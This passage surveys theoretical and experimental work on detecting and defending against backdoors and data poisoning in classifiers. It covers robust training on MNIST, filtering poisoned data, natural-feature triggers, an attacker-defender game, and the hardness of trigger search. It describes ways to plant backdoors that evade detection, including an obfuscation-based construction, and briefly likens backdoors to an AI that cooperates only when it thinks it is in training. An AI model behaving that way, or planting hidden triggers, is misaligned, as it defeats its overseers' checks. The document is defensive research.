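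If the learner rejects the classifier, more than a 2ε fraction of the training set is poisoned, because the true classifier makes robust errors only on poisoned examples. If the learner keeps the classifier and a reasonably large share of the training set is clean, the classifier makes few robust errors on the clean examples, and therefore few on new inputs.

However, the learner has to know which patches the attacker might use, and none of those patches can change an input's true label. This is a strong assumption. If the learner's list of patches leaves out the real trigger, the training may not protect against it. If the list includes changes that turn a 3 into an 8, no classifier can have a low robust loss, and the learner will reject clean data too. Manoj and Blum suggest that the assumption is natural for short shifts of inputs with a large margin, much as in their result on norm-limited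 training. Even then, minimising the robust loss may take too much computing time.

One experiment tested the idea on MNIST with a small neural network. The trigger was a faint X in the top left corner that changed each pixel by at most 30 percent of the brightness range. The robust loss couldn't be minimised exactly, so the experiment used adversarial training, which searches for a harmful change to each training image and trains the network on the altered image. The search allowed any pattern of changes up to 30 percent per pixel, so training required no knowledge of the X. The table shows the results with 0 as the target digit.

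| Poison fraction | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, adversarial training | Robust loss on training set, adversarial training | Clean test error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 2% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 24% | 3% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 41% | 6% |

The robust loss is roughly the loss on clean data plus the poison fraction, as expected of a classifier that resists the trigger and so gets nearly every poisoned example wrong. The backdoor failed almost completely even when 30 percent of the data was poisoned.

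Detection was less clear. A robust loss of 13 percent looks suspicious only if you know that clean data would give about 9 percent, and the estimates could be off by about 2 points. Manoj and Blum chose MNIST because networks can become reasonably robust on it. On harder tasks, where the robust loss is high even without poison, the increase would be easier to miss. Measuring the robust loss after ordinary training would not have helped, because it was 100 percent at every poison fraction, including zero.

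### Filtering out the poison

Many defences try to remove the poisoned examples before the final training run. Manoj and Blum prove that removing them is nearly equivalent to learning a classifier that resists every allowed patch.

In Theorem 17, the poison makes up at most a third of the training set. Suppose a filter keeps nearly all the clean examples, though it may also leave some poison, and some classifier has a low robust loss on the filtered set. The learner can then minimise the robust loss on that set to get a classifier that makes few robust errors on the remaining clean examples. Since the filter removed hardly any clean examples, the classifier also makes few robust errors on new inputs.

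Theorem 18 covers the other direction, from robust training to filtering, when at most a sixth of the training set is poisoned. The defender splits the training set at random into two halves, trains a robust classifier on each, and uses it to check the other half. A robust classifier gives a poisoned input its true label, not the attacker's, so deleting every example whose label differs from the classifier's prediction removes most of the poison. Each classifier has to check the half it was not trained on because its guarantee covers only new examples.

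With 60,000 training examples, 10 percent poison and a robust loss of 1 percent, the proof guarantees that filtering leaves at most 360 of the 6,000 poisoned examples and deletes at most 1,200 clean ones. The robust learner must tolerate twice the original poison fraction, partly because one half of the data may get more than its share of the poison. Manoj and Blum regard this factor of 2 as a limitation of their analysis.

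Robust learning is therefore at least as hard as filtering, because anyone with a robust learning method can use it as a filter. This equivalence applies to the amount of data needed, and extends to computing time only where the learner can minimise the robust loss efficiently, as with linear classifiers and certain simple sets of shifts.

### Triggers that look like natural features

A defender who doesn't know the possible patches must first find a way to tell a trigger from a natural feature. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that this is impossible without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other images then made the trained network more likely to label them "cat".

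A photograph collection in which many cats happened to wear hats could produce the same training set as an attacker who added the hats deliberately. A method that uses only the training set must give the same answer in both cases, so it can't determine whether an attacker was involved. Some triggers don't require poisoning. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to an image can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and they cite earlier work in which antlers had a similar effect for the "deer" class in CIFAR-10.

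Given the allowed patches, Manoj and Blum's learner resolves the ambiguity. If adding a hat never changes which animal is in a picture, robust training teaches the network to ignore hats, whether or not an attacker added them.

Other defences make different assumptions, and Khaddaj and colleagues describe how each can fail.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the network's features | An attacker who knows the defence can design poison that mixes with the clean examples |
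| The trigger is small or has a known shape | The attacker can use a natural-looking trigger such as a hat |
| Learning the poisoned examples does not help on clean ones | Correctly labelled poison can help |
| Common features are enough for the ordinary task | Many real tasks also depend on rare features, so useful guarantees cover only a few poisoned examples |

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let *g*(*k*) be the average margin by which the network classifies examples with a given feature correctly, according to their training labels, when exactly *k* other examples with that feature are in the training set. The feature's strength is

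$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k),$$

the gain from one more example. An effective backdoor must raise *g* from a low value without poison to a high value with all of it, so *s* must be large somewhere in between. If some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the weaker one first.

To estimate strength without knowing the trigger, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 for each attack. They measured how including each training image changed the results on the others, and searched for groups of images that strongly improved the results on one another. Without a defence, the networks correctly classified between 11 and 76 percent of triggered images, depending on the attack. After they removed the 10 or 20 percent of images that scored highest in this search and retrained, the share classified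 correctly rose to between 83 and 85 percent. Clean accuracy fell by about 2 or 3 points.

An earlier method based on the third assumption in the table did slightly better than the new method in six of the eight tests. But in one test with correctly labelled poison, it reached only 71 percent, compared with 85 percent for the new method.

The assumption failed in one test because the network learned the trigger too easily. With 5 percent poison, a random half of the data already contained so many poisoned images that another one made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Strength separated poisoned from clean images with a score of 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. Training on random 30 percent subsets raised the score to 0.99. Adding poisoned images must produce a large gain somewhere between no poison and all of it, but the defender may not be measuring at that point.

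The method also ranks images but doesn't determine whether any are poisoned, so on a clean dataset it would still remove the images with the strongest natural features, such as those of a rare dog breed.

### A game for detecting triggers in a trained model

A defender may receive only a finished model, perhaps from an attacker who edited it directly. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define what it means to defend a hypothesis class in this setting. Here the trigger is a single complete input, not a pattern that can be added to many inputs. The game has four moves:

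1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution *D* of ordinary inputs and an original classifier *f* from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger *x*\* from *D*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier *f*\* from the same class. It must give *x*\* a different label from *f*, but disagree with *f* on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives *f* with a new random input, or *f*\* with the trigger. The defender must decide which pair it is.

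The defender can inspect the classifier completely and draw random inputs with the classifier's labels, but never gets both classifiers to compare. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with at least that probability against every attacker. Defendability therefore requires the defender to recognise a trigger when it arrives, but not to find one in advance.

The trigger must be random, and the attacker must choose *f* before seeing it. Otherwise the attacker could remove an existing backdoor instead of adding one. Suppose the inputs are 20-bit strings, all equally likely, and each classifier in the class labels exactly one string 1 and the rest 0. An attacker who saw the trigger *x*\* before choosing *f* could pick an *f* that labels only *x*\* as 1 and an *f*\* that labels only some other random string as 1. Whether the defender received *f* or *f*\*, they would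 almost always see a classifier that labels one random string 1, together with an unrelated input labelled 0. The defender could do no better than guess, even though the class has a VC dimension of only 1.

If the moves happen in the right order, *f* almost certainly labels the random trigger 0, so *f*\* must label it 1. The defender can reject any input labelled 1 and will wrongly reject only about one clean input in a million.

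### How VC dimension limits the defender

With unlimited computing time, the VC dimension *d* almost completely determines how well a defender can do. Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest confidence any method can guarantee lies between

$$1 - 15d\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(d-1)\varepsilon,$$

except that neither limit falls below one half, which guessing achieves. Linear classifiers with nine features have a VC dimension of 10, which gives the following limits.

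| Share of ordinary inputs the backdoor may change | Some defender wins at least | No defender can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 98.5% | 99.955% |
| 0.1% | 85% | 99.55% |
| 1% | 50% | 95.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 55% |

The gap between the limits comes from the constants in the proof. A backdoor that changes very few ordinary inputs is easier to detect, because the classifier must then behave oddly at the trigger compared with elsewhere. For linear classifiers on images of 784 black-or-white pixels, *d* is 785, and the 98.5 percent guarantee requires ε to be about 0.0001 percent.

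The upper limit on the defender's success rate comes from a simple attack. With *d* = 10 and ε = 1 percent, the attacker takes ten inputs that the class can label in every possible way. They give nine of them a probability of 1 percent each and the tenth 91 percent, then choose the labels of the nine at random. If the trigger is one of the nine, the attacker flips only its label. Every labelling was equally likely, so the defender can only guess. This happens 9 percent of the time, so the defender can succeed at most 91 + 4.5 = 95.5 percent of the time.

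The defender's method uses learning, in a proof adapted from Hanneke and colleagues. It tries to predict how the original classifier would label the suspicious input and rejects the input if the received classifier gives a different label. For *d* = 10 and ε = 0.1 percent, it works as follows:

- Draw 200 random inputs and label them with the received classifier.
- Use these examples to predict the label of the suspicious input. With clean labels, the best general prediction method is wrong at most 5 percent of the time on average.
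- Repeat this many times with new random inputs, and reject the suspicious input if most predictions disagree with the received classifier.

If the classifier has a backdoor, the chance that a sample includes any input whose label the attacker changed is at most 200 × 0.1 percent = 20 percent. With 1,000 repetitions, the probability that changed labels spoil a quarter or more of the votes is therefore below 1 percent.

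Larger samples would make each prediction more accurate on clean data but also be more likely to include changed labels. Voting can't correct every error, because some inputs are hard to predict from any sample. A randomly chosen trigger is unlikely to be one of these inputs, but an attacker who could choose the trigger would look for one.

VC dimension is more useful here than it was for judging whether a class can learn a backdoor, because the attacker can always choose a data distribution on which the class is most flexible.

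### When the defender's computing time is limited

The best general prediction method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method can reach any desired confidence, as long as ε is small enough. Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can predict with the efficient learner and take the same vote.

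A class of functions can be defendable without being efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a class of $2^n$ random functions on *n*-bit inputs, which every program can look up. No efficient learner can predict such a function, but any two of them almost certainly disagree on about half of all inputs. The attacker therefore has no second function close enough to the first, and the defender wins by accepting everything. The result also holds if each function may have one exceptional input. This makes backdoors possible, but the defender can read the exception in the function's description. Christiano and colleagues concede that the example is contrived.

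Decision trees are a more natural case. Suppose all inputs are equally likely and every tree in the class has at most *s* leaves. The defender counts the different input bits the tree checks before answering, which is the depth of the leaf it reaches, and rejects the input if the leaf is too deep.

A leaf at depth *k* receives a fraction $2^{-k}$ of all inputs. The original and backdoored trees give the trigger different labels, so they also differ on every other input that reaches the same two leaves. If those leaves are at depths *k* and *k*\*, the share of inputs that reach both is at least $2^{-(k+k^*)}$, and this share can't exceed ε. When ε is tiny, at least one of the leaves must therefore be deep. The original tree's leaf is unlikely to be deep, because a random input rarely reaches a very deep leaf in a tree with few leaves.

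For trees with 1,000 leaves and a confidence of 99 percent, the defender rejects any input that reaches a depth of 17 or more. The proof requires ε to be below one in ten billion. The test evaluates the tree once and needs no random examples, whereas learning the tree takes many. Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that learns such trees from uniformly random examples alone.

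Such a test is harder to design for other programs. Christiano and colleagues describe two logical formulas that disagree on only one input, although every operation in the backdoored formula receives each combination of values at least an eighth of the time. A defender who looked for rarely used combinations would find none.

There is a proof that Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations, have no efficient defence if certain cryptographic tools exist. One tool is indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The other is a pseudorandom function whose secret key the attacker can puncture at one input. The punctured key computes the function at every other input but reveals nothing useful about the output at the punctured one.

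The original circuit is an obfuscated copy of the pseudorandom function. The attacker also obfuscates the backdoored circuit, which contains the key punctured at the trigger and the wrong output for that one input. An efficient defender can't see that the program treats one input specially or work out the correct output for that input, so their chance of winning is barely better than one half.

The obstacle to defence is entirely computational. With 100-bit inputs and circuits that take a million bits to describe, a defender with unlimited time would almost never lose, because the VC dimension is at most a million and the backdoor changes the circuit's output on only one input in $2^{100}$.

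Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction. Kaneko shows that a trigger rule is efficiently learnable if it enters only through labels, so poisoning that works only through labels can't install a rule hidden in this way.

The positive results are also limited because they assume a random trigger, while a real attacker usually chooses it. Christiano and colleagues also use backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates only when subtle cues suggest it is in training, and those cues need not be random either. They find learning-based defences unsatisfying in this case because a similar learning process would have produced the problem. They place more hope in methods that inspect how the model reaches its answer, as the depth test does.

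A defender can also sometimes repair a model's answers without detecting a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) gives methods that do this using only the model's outputs. According to Christiano and colleagues, these include efficient methods for functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial.

### Deciding whether a trigger exists

A defender who inspects a model before using it has no suspicious input to test, so they must search for a trigger. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, determines how hard this is in the worst case. The problem is to decide whether some patch makes a given ReLU network assign a given target label to every input in a given region of allowed inputs. The patch covers fixed positions, and each position has a finite list of possible values.

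Checking a single proposed patch is already hard, although one patched input that doesn't get the target label is enough to rule it out. The defender also has to search over patches. A 3 × 3 patch with 256 brightness levels per pixel has about 5 × 10²¹ possible versions, and the defender would have to check each one against all inputs.

The polynomial hierarchy classifies problems by how "there is" and "for all" alternate, and problems of the form "there is a patch such that for all inputs..." belong to its second level. Wurm proves that the trigger problem is complete for this level, so it is as hard as any problem there. The proof turns a logical formula into a network. The patch sets some of the formula's variables, the rest of the input sets the others, and the network counts how many parts of the formula are true. Finding a working patch then answers a question already known to be complete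 for the second level.

Certifying that a network is robust around a given input belongs to the first level of the polynomial hierarchy. Unless the hierarchy collapses, which most researchers consider unlikely, no method can solve every case of the trigger problem with a polynomial number of calls to a robustness checker. Programs such as Neural Cleanse search for triggers heuristically, so they aren't guaranteed to find every one.

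The proof requires a finite list of patch values. With continuous values, a patch could set a variable halfway between true and false, so the network treats both the variable and its opposite as false. Wurm leaves open whether the continuous problem is equally hard. He suggests this difference may explain why searches over continuous values sometimes find triggers that nobody planted. The explanation is less convincing for ordinary images, whose 256 brightness levels include values very close to halfway. Grosse and colleagues also found that patterns recovered from clean networks worked on real images, so at least some of these triggers are not artefacts of the search.

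Worst-case hardness means that, under standard assumptions, no method is both fast and correct on every network. The hard cases in the proof are networks built from logical formulas, so the networks people actually train may be easier to check. The hardness result also depends on letting the patch grow. A patch of nine black-or-white pixels has only 512 versions, and a defender can run a verification program on each.

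Unlike the cryptographic constructions of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, Wurm's theorem does not give an attacker a way to produce hard cases, but it also needs no cryptographic assumption.

The trigger problem also differs from the question a defender usually wants to answer. In Wurm's definition, a trigger is a pattern that gives every input in the allowed region the target label. A planted patch that works on 99 percent of images may therefore not be a trigger, and a natural pattern may be one even in a network that nobody poisoned.
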